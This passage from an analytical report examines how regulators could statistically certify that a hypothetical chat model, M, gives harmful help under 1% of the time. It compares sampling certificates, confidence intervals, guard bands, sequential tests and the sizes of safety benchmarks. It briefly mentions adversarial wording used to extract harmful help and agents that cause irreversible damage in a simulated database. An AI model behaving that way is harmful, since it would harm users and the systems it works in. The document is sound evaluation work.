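*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method from one image to a whole category. It draws a representative set of images, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly and averages the results. It then calculates the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average may lie from its true value. In a test with 100 images per category, the average scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%, with an allowed error of 5%. If that means percentage points, even the best category could have a failure rate of about 5%, far above M's limit.

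The averages also leave out images that the network gets wrong before anyone alters them, which were 6.3% of ordinary test images. A regulator who read 99.91% as the share of all images that the network handles correctly would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

### Can the method verify a limit of one in a billion?

Levy and Perl note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion needs at 99% confidence, but they do not give the answer. For outcomes scored between 0 and 1, the error must be no larger than the limit itself, even if the tester sees no failures:

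ln(1/0.01) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

This would take about 73 million years at 1,000 images a second. By an exact calculation, a test with no failures needs about 4.6 billion independent samples, which would take 53 days at the same speed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

gRoMA could need fewer samples than the formula suggests because it averages RoMA's estimates, which may vary much less than yes-or-no outcomes. But Hoeffding's inequality requires the possible range of those values to be known in advance. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz estimated the range from the values themselves, which makes the guarantee weaker than it appears.

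RoMA estimates the probability of rare failures by extrapolating from a normal distribution instead of counting them. In a normal distribution, a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything much beyond three. The tester can therefore check that the middle of the distribution looks normal but has almost no evidence about the tail, which determines whether the model passes. If the tester's estimate of the standard deviation is also 5% too low, a calculated probability of one in a billion is actually more than five in a billion.

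Experiments support RoMA only at failure rates much higher than M's limit. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on small networks and found differences of at most one percentage point. Those networks had failure rates between about 10% and 95%. For one of them, RoMA implied a rate of 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%, an error as large as M's limit itself.

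The units in the braking example do not match either. The limit is one failure in a billion per hour, but RoMA and gRoMA calculate a probability per altered image, and Levy and Perl compare the two directly. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion. In practice the car may still stop despite one misread image, so the developer needs a model of how errors on single images lead to a failure to stop.

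### Applying the method to a chat model

RoMA needs confidence scores for a fixed set of categories, though not the network's weights. A closed chat service may return only text. Even if it also returns the probability of each word, those probabilities are not a confidence score for a category such as "harmful help". The language models in Levy, Ashrov and Katz's experiments were small classifiers that labelled sentences as positive or negative.

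The assumption of a normal distribution also often fails. In Levy and Katz's image experiments, fewer than 13% of images had normally distributed scores before rescaling. After rescaling, RoMA produced results for 82% to 90% of images. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz replaced words in sentences with similar ones, the scores were normal for 75% to 82% of sentences. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normal even after rescaling. The estimates were still close to the exact answer, but they lacked the formal guarantee.

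If the scores do not fit, Levy and Perl suggest checking every possible input, which is rarely practical, or narrowing the input domain until the scores fit. Narrowing the domain undermines the first stage, because the authority chose the original domain to reflect how people use the system. Levy and Perl would require the certificate to identify the uncertified areas, but a buyer could easily overlook them.

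They acknowledge other limits. Random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the system fails badly, and a certificate based on a poorly chosen domain can be weak evidence of real safety. The method also covers only random variation, not deliberate attacks. This is a serious gap for M because people who want dangerous help will look for wording that gets it.

Separating the two stages is still useful without RoMA. M's authority can publish the 1% limit, the reasoning behind it and the population of requests before anyone runs a test. The tester can then draw requests at random and count failures, which is practical at 1% and requires no confidence scores. If the authority had instead concluded that the limit should be one in a billion, no affordable test of this kind could show that M met it. On the same problem in drug trials, EMA's draft says the sponsor should admit when a trial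 of feasible size cannot rule out an unacceptable difference, and should not choose a margin merely because the trial can meet it.

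## Which confidence interval should decide the verdict?

With the limit fixed at 1%, M's authority still has to specify how the tester will calculate the upper bound. Statisticians use several methods, and their results differ most when failures are rare, as they will be for any model that comes close to passing. If M gives harmful help on 5 of 1,000 independent requests, it passes under one widely used formula, which puts the 95% upper bound at 0.87%, but fails under an exact calculation, which puts it at 1.05%.

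A gate like M's should use the exact method with a one-sided bound, and the authority should write both into the rule before anyone runs a test. The other methods are suited to other purposes, and M would pass more easily under two of them than the authority intended.

### The Wald interval

The best-known formula, the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal distribution. If p̂ is the observed score and *n* the number of trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound is:

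p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The formula's weakness is that it estimates uncertainty from the observed score. If a tester happens to draw an easy sample, the smaller number of failures lowers both the score and the margin added to it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) avoids the Wald interval because, with no failures, it shrinks to a single point at zero and so implies certainty. A Wald gate would pass any model with no failures in ten trials, and a model that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of that result.

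The two-sided version can also include impossible values. With 3 failures in 1,000 trials, it starts at −0.04%.

In M's case the Wald bound is 0.73% after 4 failures and 0.87% after 5, so both results pass. Six failures give 1.002%, which narrowly fails. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% has 5 or fewer failures, and so passes, about 6.6% of the time, which exceeds the authority's 5% limit on the risk of a false pass. *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) recommends the Wald method only for large samples and proportions above about 0.1, which is ten times M's limit.

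### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, works backwards from each possible true rate. For a candidate rate *p*, the tester asks whether the observed number of failures would be surprising, and measures the surprise with the standard error that belongs to *p* instead of the one estimated from the sample. The interval contains every *p* that survives this check. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the resulting formula, whose upper end is:

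[p̂ + z²/2n + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *z* = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound, M's bound is 0.89% after 4 failures and 1.02% after 5. The formula from Feng and colleagues that put M's critical score at 0.48% is the same test written another way, so it always gives the same verdict.

The Wilson bound stays above zero when there are no failures, but it is slightly too low there. After 268 trials without a failure, it drops just below 1% and M passes. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% gets through 268 trials without a failure 6.8% of the time. Wilson's method is approximate, and it is least accurate when the cut-off is 0 or 1 failures. At 1,000 trials, it gives the same cut-off as the exact method.

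### The exact interval

Clopper and Pearson proposed the exact method in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in *n* independent trials, and needs no normal approximation. The one-sided 95% upper bound after *k* failures is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(k failures) = 0.05, where P(i failures) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

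Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the solution. For 4 failures in 1,000 trials it is 0.913%, so M passes. With 5 failures it is 1.048%.

With no failures in n prompts, the equation gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Kaur applies the exact formula to existing benchmarks, where no harmful answers to 520 prompts would give an upper bound of 0.57%, and none to 2,100 would give 0.14%.

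The method guarantees that the bound is at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever the sample size or true rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies automated control policies that testers can observe only from outside. It uses this method because of the guarantee and calls the normal approximation unsafe for critical reliability claims.

The method adds some extra caution because failures come in whole numbers, so the tester can rarely set the risk at exactly 5%. With 1,000 trials, a cut-off of 4 failures gives M's authority a risk of 2.9%, while a cut-off of 5 would give 6.6%. The method always uses the safer cut-off. This disadvantages developers, because a few more acceptable models fail to pass.

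Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use for their certificates, also gives a guarantee but needs far more trials. After 4 failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on M's failure rate is 4.3%. Even with no failures it would be 3.9%, so M could never pass a test of this size.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution for M's failure rate and updates it with the results. The usual prior is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*, and the tester uses its 95th percentile as the upper bound. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

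If *a* and *b* are both 1, the prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. M's upper bound after 4 failures is then 0.912%, almost identical to the exact one. Given this prior, the tester can also say there is a 97% probability that M's failure rate is below 1%, which a confidence interval does not allow. After 5 failures the probability is 93%.

The result depends on the prior, even when the prior looks neutral. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, sets *a* and *b* to 0.5 and gives a little more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With this prior, the upper bound after 5 failures is 0.98%, so M passes. The risk of passing a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% is again 6.6%.

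A prior that favours the developer has a much larger effect. Suppose M's developer persuades the authority to count its earlier work as 1,000 trials without a failure, and the tester builds this into the prior. M could then give harmful help on 8 of 1,000 requests and still pass, with an upper bound of 0.72% instead of 1.44%. Earlier evidence can be good, but the authority should fix the uniform prior in the rule unless it has examined that evidence as carefully as the new test.

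The table gives the results for M with 1,000 independent trials. The last column shows how often each one-sided rule would pass a model with a failure rate of exactly 1%.

| Method | Upper bound, 0 failures | Upper bound, 4 failures | Upper bound, 5 failures | Top of two-sided 95% interval, 4 failures | Cut-off (one-sided) | Risk of a false pass at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0.73% | 0.87% | 0.79% | 5 | 6.6% |
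| Wilson | 0.27% | 0.89% | 1.02% | 1.02% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.30% | 0.91% | 1.05% | 1.02% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.30% | 0.91% | 1.05% | 1.02% | 4 | 2.9% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 0.84% | 0.98% | 0.95% | 5 | 6.6% |
| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 4.27% | 4.37% | 4.69% | none | 0% |

### One-sided or two-sided?

With 4 failures, whether M passes depends on whether the gate uses a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval, a choice many readers would not notice. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.91%, which is below the limit. The exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.11% to 1.02%, so its upper end is above the limit.

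Both calculations are correct. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% risk of missing the true rate equally between its two ends, so anyone who compares only the top with the limit is applying a 2.5% risk of a false pass. M's authority accepted 5%, which corresponds to the one-sided bound. That bound is also the top of a two-sided 90% interval, so a tester who wants to show both ends can report a 90% interval of 0.14% to 0.91%.

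An authority may well prefer the stricter version. It would lower the cut-off for M from 4 failures to 3 and the risk at the limit from 2.9% to 1.0%, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass 26% of the time instead of 44%. The authority must settle the question before the test, because if M fails 4 times, the developer will argue for the looser version and M's critics for the stricter one.

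### The debate about language-model tests

Current arguments over these intervals go back to a 2024 paper by Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a large unseen population and recommends a 95% interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, based on the central limit theorem. For yes-or-no results, this is the Wald interval. He also suggests reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and using clustered standard errors for groups of related questions.

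Miller wanted to help researchers compare models. His invented examples have scores between about 63% and 92% on tests of 164 to 9,622 questions, and the Wald interval works well for most of them. A score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points by any sensible method.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that many newer tests are much smaller. Specialised questions are expensive to write and grade, so a test may contain only tens or hundreds of them. On one 20-question test of tool use, some intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

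Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to check how often each type of interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 tests in total. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results to estimate their uncertainty, also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it. They recommend either a Wilson or a Bayesian interval and consider the exact interval too wide.

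The 92.5% figure makes the Wald interval look better than it would be in a safety test. Most of the simulated models had success rates far from 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is good. For a model with a 1% failure rate and 100 trials, the interval's exact coverage is only 63%, because 37% of such tests produce no failures and the Wald interval is then a single point at zero.

The simulation also favours the Bayesian method slightly, because the main experiment drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as the CLT method's. This evidence is useful for someone testing many different models. But a gate's risk has to hold for a model whose true rate is at the limit, and good average coverage does not ensure that.

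They warn in their title against using the CLT for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but they decline to name a number above which it is safe. M shows why, since the Wald rule still has a 6.6% risk of a false pass with 1,000 trials. The expected number of failures is what matters, and at M's limit it is only 10. With 10,000 trials and 100 expected failures, the Wald cut-off would be 84 and the exact cut-off 83, and the Wald risk would be about 5.7%.

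Coverage figures also don't distinguish intervals that lie entirely below the true rate from those that lie entirely above it. In M's test, a two-sided 95% Wald interval would contain a true rate of 1% about 92.7% of the time. It would lie entirely below that rate about 6.6% of the time, making the model look safer than it is, and entirely above it about 0.7% of the time. A researcher comparing two chatbots may care equally about both kinds of miss, but an authority deciding whether to pass M cares mainly about intervals that are too low.

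*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated the coverage of 95% intervals across many sample sizes and rates. Coverage was consistently below 95% for the Wald interval and almost always above it for the exact interval. Wilson's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95% but fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations. The paper favors the Agresti-Coull interval, a relative of Wilson's whose coverage never fell below 92.5%, but concludes that users can choose any of the intervals except Wald. That advice is reasonable for a research paper, but a gate needs one method in writing because the choice of interval can decide whether M passes.

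Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, focuses on tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against the bootstrap. He offers software that chooses a method automatically, aims for coverage slightly above the stated level, and reports no statistics below 15 items. He also cites a count that found statistics in only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers, so in much of the field the practical alternative to a good interval is no interval. He warns about grading by language models as well. No interval in this section corrects the errors those models make, so they need a separate remedy.

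Miller's formula and the code from Bowyer and colleagues both return two-sided intervals, so a tester who copies the upper limit of a 95% interval into M's report applies the stricter rule without choosing to.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* instead fits a statistical model to all the questions and systems at once. When its assumptions are right, this method gives narrower intervals for the wider population of questions. A developer whose AI model narrowly missed the cut-off would welcome this method, but the authority would have to defend each assumption. The exact method assumes only that the trials are independent and come from the defined population.

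### Three decision rules

The authority also has to decide how the tester uses the interval. The table compares three rules for M, again with 1,000 trials.

| Rule | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | Who has to provide the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the limit | 0–9 failures | none | 10 or more | Nobody in particular |
| Upper bound below the limit | 0–4 | none | 5 or more | The developer |
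| Three-way | 0–4 | 5–15 | 16 or more | The developer for a pass, the authority for a fail |

The rule based only on the score passes a model with a true rate of exactly 1% nearly half the time, despite appearing neutral. The developer and the public share the risk of error, and they can reduce it only by agreeing to a longer test.

The second rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who therefore has a reason to pay for more trials. Its drawback is that M gets the same "fail" verdict for 5 failures as for 50, although only 50 would show that M breaks the limit.

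The three-way rule keeps the same standard for a pass but also requires evidence for a fail. The tester calculates a lower bound in the same way as the upper one and declares a fail only if the lower bound is above 1%. With 16 failures, the exact lower bound is 1.006%, so M fails. With 5 to 15 failures, the interval includes the limit and the result is inconclusive. If the tester used a two-sided 95% interval instead of the two one-sided bounds, the inconclusive range would widen to 4 to 17.

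Most models near the limit will get an inconclusive result. This happens 92% of the time for a model with a true rate of exactly 1%, and more than half the time for one at 0.5%. At 2%, 85% of models fail. An authority that wants fewer inconclusive results should ask for more trials rather than change the inconclusive range.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, applied a similar rule to AI agents working in a simulated company database. He wanted to identify tasks on which an agent sometimes, but not always, caused irreversible damage. Before testing a held-out set of models, he specified that the whole exact 95% interval for the damage rate had to lie between 5% and 95%. One model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs of a task and qualified. Another caused damage in 4 of 32 runs of the same task, but its interval extended below 5%, so Khurdi recorded the damage without counting it as demonstrated.

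### Guard bands in metrology

Laboratories that check scales, gauges and blood samples have long had written rules for this problem. The standard guide, JCGM 106, is available as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It separates the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. In M's case the tolerance limit is 1%, the acceptance limit is about 0.48%, and the guard band is about 0.52 percentage points.

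Accepting any measurement within the tolerance limit is called "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". According to the guide, the chance of a wrong decision can then be as high as 50%, so users normally require the measurement to be precise enough. In one example from legal metrology, the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard error) may be at most a third of the permitted error. If M's authority applied that condition, a test that passed any score below 1% would need at least 3,564 trials. A model at the limit would still pass about half the time, but one at 1.3% or higher would pass at most about 5% of the time.

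ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for accredited laboratories, lists guard bands as multiples of the expanded uncertainty, *U*. For M with 1,000 trials, *U* is about 0.63 points at the limit. The last column applies each guard band to M.

| Guard band | Risk of false acceptance, according to ILAC | Most failures with which M would pass |
|---|---|---|
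| None | up to 50% | 9 |
| 0.83 *U* | under 5% | 4 |
| *U* | under 2.5% | 3 |
| 1.5 *U* | under 0.16% | 0 |
| 3 *U* | under 1 in a million | M cannot pass |

The second row is M's own rule, since 0.83 × 2 is roughly the multiplier 1.645. Further down the table, the normal distribution used for these figures no longer describes M well. For a risk under 0.16%, an exact calculation would allow 1 failure instead of 0. An authority can therefore use metrology's idea of a guard band but should calculate the cut-off from the binomial distribution.

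Metrologists also mean something slightly different by risk. The guide's "specific consumer's risk" is the probability that a particular accepted item does not conform, which requires a prior distribution, whereas M's 5% is the probability that a model at the limit would pass. With a uniform prior, the two happen to be close. After 4 failures, the probability that M's rate is 1% or higher is also about 3%. With a different prior, they could differ widely.

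A guard band can also sit on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% to enforce a limit of 100 km/h. They issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more, so they can be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding. OIML calls this guarded rejection, for cases where someone wants clear evidence before taking negative action. Guarded rejection suits a penalty better than a safety approval. If M failed only when the tester showed at the 5% level that it broke the limit, it could pass with 15 failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 1.5% would pass 57% of the time.

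ILAC describes a four-verdict version that splits the inconclusive range at the limit. M would get a "conditional pass" with 5 to 9 failures and a "conditional fail" with 10 to 15. The extra detail is accurate, but a developer could easily advertise a conditional pass as a pass. "Inconclusive" is the safer label, because M's upper bound with 9 failures is 1.57%.

Both documents treat the choice of rule as a decision about risk that laboratories should not make alone. OIML describes the limits as business or policy decisions, and ILAC says that the customer who specifies the rule takes on its risk. ILAC also expects the parties to agree on the rule before the measurements, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. In Britain, UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) has an appendix on the problem with allowing rules that ignore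 measurement uncertainty.

### Performance goals for medical devices

Medical-device regulators sometimes face a problem even closer to M's, when a trial gives every patient the new device and has no comparison group. FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) is the American guidance on such trials. According to RegDesk's summary, such a trial may use an objective performance criterion. This is a numerical target, based on earlier clinical studies or patient registries, that the agency can apply as a pass/fail test of safety or effectiveness. FDA's presentation *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations* lists these criteria together with performance goals.

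The arithmetic would be the same as for M. If the target for a serious complication were a rate below 1% and 5 of 1,000 patients had one, the observed rate would meet the target but the exact upper bound would not. A numerical target therefore still needs a rule for whether the observed rate or the upper bound must meet it.

A device regulator can base its threshold on how similar devices performed in past patients, though the comparison is fair only if the new patients resemble the old ones. M's authority has no comparable registry of harm from chat models, so it had to derive the 1% from the amount of harm it would tolerate.

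### After an inconclusive result

An inconclusive result should not count as a pass. If M is not yet on the market, it should stay off the market until the developer provides better evidence. If people already use M, the authority may want a fail verdict, which requires stronger evidence, before it withdraws the model, and could restrict its use in the meantime. The rule should specify these consequences in advance, since otherwise the stronger party will interpret an inconclusive result in its own favor.

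The obvious next step is more testing. An example in OIML's guide concerns a banned growth drug that also occurs naturally in some animals. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but a laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or above, when it is at least 95% sure that the sample exceeds the threshold. The sample then goes to a separate confirmation test. M's tester could likewise draw new requests from the same population, or send the disputed answers to more experienced graders.

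Repeating the test until the result is conclusive would make the gate unreliable. If the tester ran a fresh set of 1,000 trials after every inconclusive result, a model at exactly 1% would have a 37% chance of eventually passing, compared with 2.9% on a single test.

The authority can avoid this by planning a second stage before the first one starts. After an inconclusive result, the tester would run another 1,000 trials and pass M only if the two sets together contained at most 11 failures. The total risk of passing a model at the limit would then be 4.2%. A combined cut-off of 12, which the exact method gives for a single test of 2,000 trials, would raise that risk to 5.6% because M would have two chances to pass. With the cut-off of 11, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass 73% of the time instead of 44%, and the tester would run the extra trials only if the first set was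 inconclusive.

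## How many trials does a gate need?

M's authority has set its limit (1%), its accepted risk of a false pass (5%) and its method for the upper bound (exact, one-sided). It still has to decide how many requests the tester sends. If the tester sends too few, M cannot pass even with a perfect record, and if it sends only somewhat more, a good model will still often fail by chance.

### The zero-failure rule

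The shortest possible test allows no failures. If a model's true failure rate equals the limit, each trial produces an acceptable answer with probability 1 − limit, and *n* independent trials are all acceptable with probability (1 − limit)ⁿ. This is the chance of a false pass, so it must not exceed the accepted risk:

(1 − limit)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − limit)

A gate with a limit of 1% needs 299 trials. The rule of three, used in reverse, estimates this number by dividing 3 by the limit, which gives 300. The estimate is close because −ln(0.05) is about 3 and ln(1 − limit) is close to −limit when the limit is small. An authority that accepted only a 1% risk of a false pass would divide 4.6 by the limit instead.

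Halving the limit roughly doubles the number of trials needed. The last column below is based on an assumed two minutes for a person to grade each answer.

| Limit | Trials needed, all without a failure | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

Shorter tests cannot support a pass at these limits. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a suite of 100 blunt prompts about severe harms, warns that a score of 0% unsafe answers shows only that the test found no risk. A model with a failure rate of 1% would get that score 37% of the time.

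### Allowing some failures

To pass a zero-failure gate reliably, a model must be far better than the limit requires. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of M's limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 55% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about 0.017%, or one failure in 5,800 requests.

The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few failures. Factory inspectors have long done this with batches of parts. *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*, from a textbook on the subject, defines a plan by the number of items to sample and an acceptance number, which is the same as M's cut-off. For each cut-off, the tester can find the smallest number of trials that keeps the risk of a false pass at 5%.

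| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of a pass at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of a pass at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% | 46% |
| 4 | 913 | 96% | 52% |

All five plans are equally likely to reject a model at exactly 1%, but the plans with more trials are more likely to pass a good model.

The authority must choose one row before the test. If the tester started with the first plan and moved on to the next whenever M exceeded the allowed number of failures, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 12% of the time.

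The table also shows that 1,000 trials is an inefficient choice for M. The cut-off is 4 for any number of trials from 913 to 1,048, so the last 87 trials only give M more chances to fail. A model at 0.5% passes 52% of the time with 913 trials but 44% with 1,000. At 1,049 trials the cut-off rises to 5, and the same model passes 57% of the time.

### Power and the operating-characteristic curve

The last two columns of that table show each plan's power, the probability that a model with a given acceptable failure rate passes. A power figure means little unless the tester names that rate. An operating-characteristic curve shows the probability of passing across the range of true failure rates. Here are points on the curves for three plans.

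| True failure rate | 299 trials, 0 allowed | 1,000 trials, 4 allowed | 1,941 trials, 12 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% | 82% |
| 0.7% | 12% | 17% | 40% |
| 1.0% (at the limit) | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.0% |

An ideal gate would pass every model below 1% and no model at or above it, so its curve would drop vertically at the limit. Real curves slope downward, and more trials make them steeper. The 299-trial curve is already falling at 0.1%, so that gate barely separates good models from mediocre ones.

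### Choosing the trials and the cut-off together

The authority can design the gate from two numbers instead of one. It has already accepted a 5% risk of passing a model at 1%. It now also names a failure rate that it considers clearly good enough and the chance it wants such a model to have of passing, say 80%. The tester then works through the cut-offs in order:

1. Start with a cut-off of 0 and find the smallest number of trials that keeps the risk of a false pass at 5%.
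2. Calculate the chance that a model at the good rate passes this plan.
3. If the chance is below 80%, raise the cut-off by one and repeat.

Checking plans in order of increasing length finds the shortest one that meets both conditions. The number of trials it needs depends heavily on how close the good rate is to the limit.

| Rate that should pass at least 80% of the time | Trials | Failures allowed |
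|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 628 | 2 |
| 0.3% | 913 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 1,941 | 12 |
| 0.7% | 5,876 | 46 |

With a good rate of 0.8%, the test would need about 14,000 trials. The choice of good rate depends partly on who pays for the trials. A developer whose model fails 0.7% of the time meets the requirement and could reasonably ask for the longer test. The authority could just as reasonably reply that the developer should pay for it, because the extra trials protect the developer from a false fail and leave the public's 5% risk unchanged.

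### Stopping early with Wald's sequential test

All these plans fix the number of trials in advance, which can waste effort. If a plan allows three failures in 773 trials and a model fails three of its first 50, it will almost certainly not pass, so there is little reason to run all of the remaining 723. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, avoids this waste by checking the evidence after every trial and stopping once there is enough to decide.

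The test compares two failure rates, which for M could be the 1% limit and a good rate of 0.2%. The tester keeps a running score, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results so far would be at 0.2% than at 1%. The authority accepts a 5% risk of a false pass and wants a model that fails 0.2% of the time to pass at least 90% of the time.

1. The score starts at 0.
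2. After each acceptable answer, the tester adds ln(0.998 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.008.
3. After each failure, the tester subtracts ln(0.01 ÷ 0.002), or about 1.61.
4. If the score reaches ln(1 ÷ 0.05), about 3.0, M passes.
5. If the score falls to −ln(1 ÷ 0.10), about −2.3, the test ends without a pass.
6. Otherwise the tester draws another request.

M passes after 373 trials if it never fails, or after 574 if it fails once, because one failure offsets about 200 acceptable answers. The test ends without a pass if M fails twice within the first 115 trials.

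The risk of a false pass stays below 5% even though the tester looks at the results hundreds of times. M passes only when its results are at least 20 times as probable at 0.2% as at 1%. A model at exactly 1% has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching that ratio, however long the test runs. *agent-risk* (2026), which uses Wald's test to assess changes to AI agents, takes its thresholds from the same formulas and cites Ville's inequality, the theorem behind this guarantee. It also covers what happens when the tester runs out of prepared cases. Running out lowers the chance that a good model passes but does not raise the risk of a false pass, so M's authority can safely cap the length of the test.

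With these settings, a model at 0.2% passes 94% of the time after an average of about 550 trials, a little over a quarter fewer than the 773 needed by the fixed plan with similar power. A model at 1% passes less than 5% of the time, and its test usually ends sooner, after about 320 trials on average. In their 2026 workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to capability gates and report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

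How many trials the sequential test saves depends on which plan it is compared with. A model that never fails needs 373 trials to pass the sequential test but only 299 to pass the zero-failure plan. The sequential test is best for a developer who expects an occasional failure and an authority that wants to reject bad models quickly.

A sequential test also has practical drawbacks. The tester must put the requests in random order, because a run of easy ones at the start could produce an early pass. If people grade the answers, the tester will probably work in batches of 50 or 100, which requires some extra trials but does not weaken the guarantee. The ordinary exact bound is no longer valid for the final count, because the results determined when the test ended. An early stop without a pass should count as inconclusive, since a model at 0.5% ends that way about half the time.

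### Many published tests are too short

The published negative findings that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticise had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the findings' policy claims. For example, if a capability counts as dangerous once a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, the zero-failure rule requires 29 attempts without a success. An evaluator who stops after 10 has a 35% chance of seeing no success from a model right at the threshold, so no result from 10 attempts could justify the claim that the capability is absent.

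Comparisons between models need even more data. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examined a claim that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. The public evidence, from two sets of 250 and 313 prompts, would not have supported the claim at the usual significance levels. The claim was still supported because the original work also used larger internal datasets, which outsiders could not examine.

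For each of eight widely used test suites, Kaur calculated the chance that a model with a given harm rate would give no harmful answers. She also simulated how often each suite would detect that one model was twice as safe as another. The table shows four of the suites. For a given harm rate, the chance of no harmful answers depends only on the suite's size.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean sheet at a 1% harm rate | At 0.1% | Chance of detecting a halving from 1% |
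|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 15% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2% | 67% | 19% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 23% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | almost 0% | 12% | 59% |

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to test a limit of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Even the suites that can test a 1% limit are too small to show reliably that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate, because an 80% chance of detecting that change takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

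Kaur makes clear that this audit considers only the size of the suites. Two of them do not measure harmful answers. XSTest uses safe prompts to check for excessive refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The calculations also assume that the prompts are independent, so near-copies would make a suite weaker than its size suggests.

### How much a clean sheet should change someone's mind

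Kaur's main argument concerns a different question from the one M's gate answers. An upper bound gives the failure rates that the data have not ruled out. Kaur asks how far a result should shift belief between two particular rates, an "elevated" one and an "acceptable" one that is, in her examples, half as high. She uses the likelihood ratio, as Wald did, but for a test of fixed length. For a clean sheet of *n* trials it is:

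[(1 − elevated rate) ÷ (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

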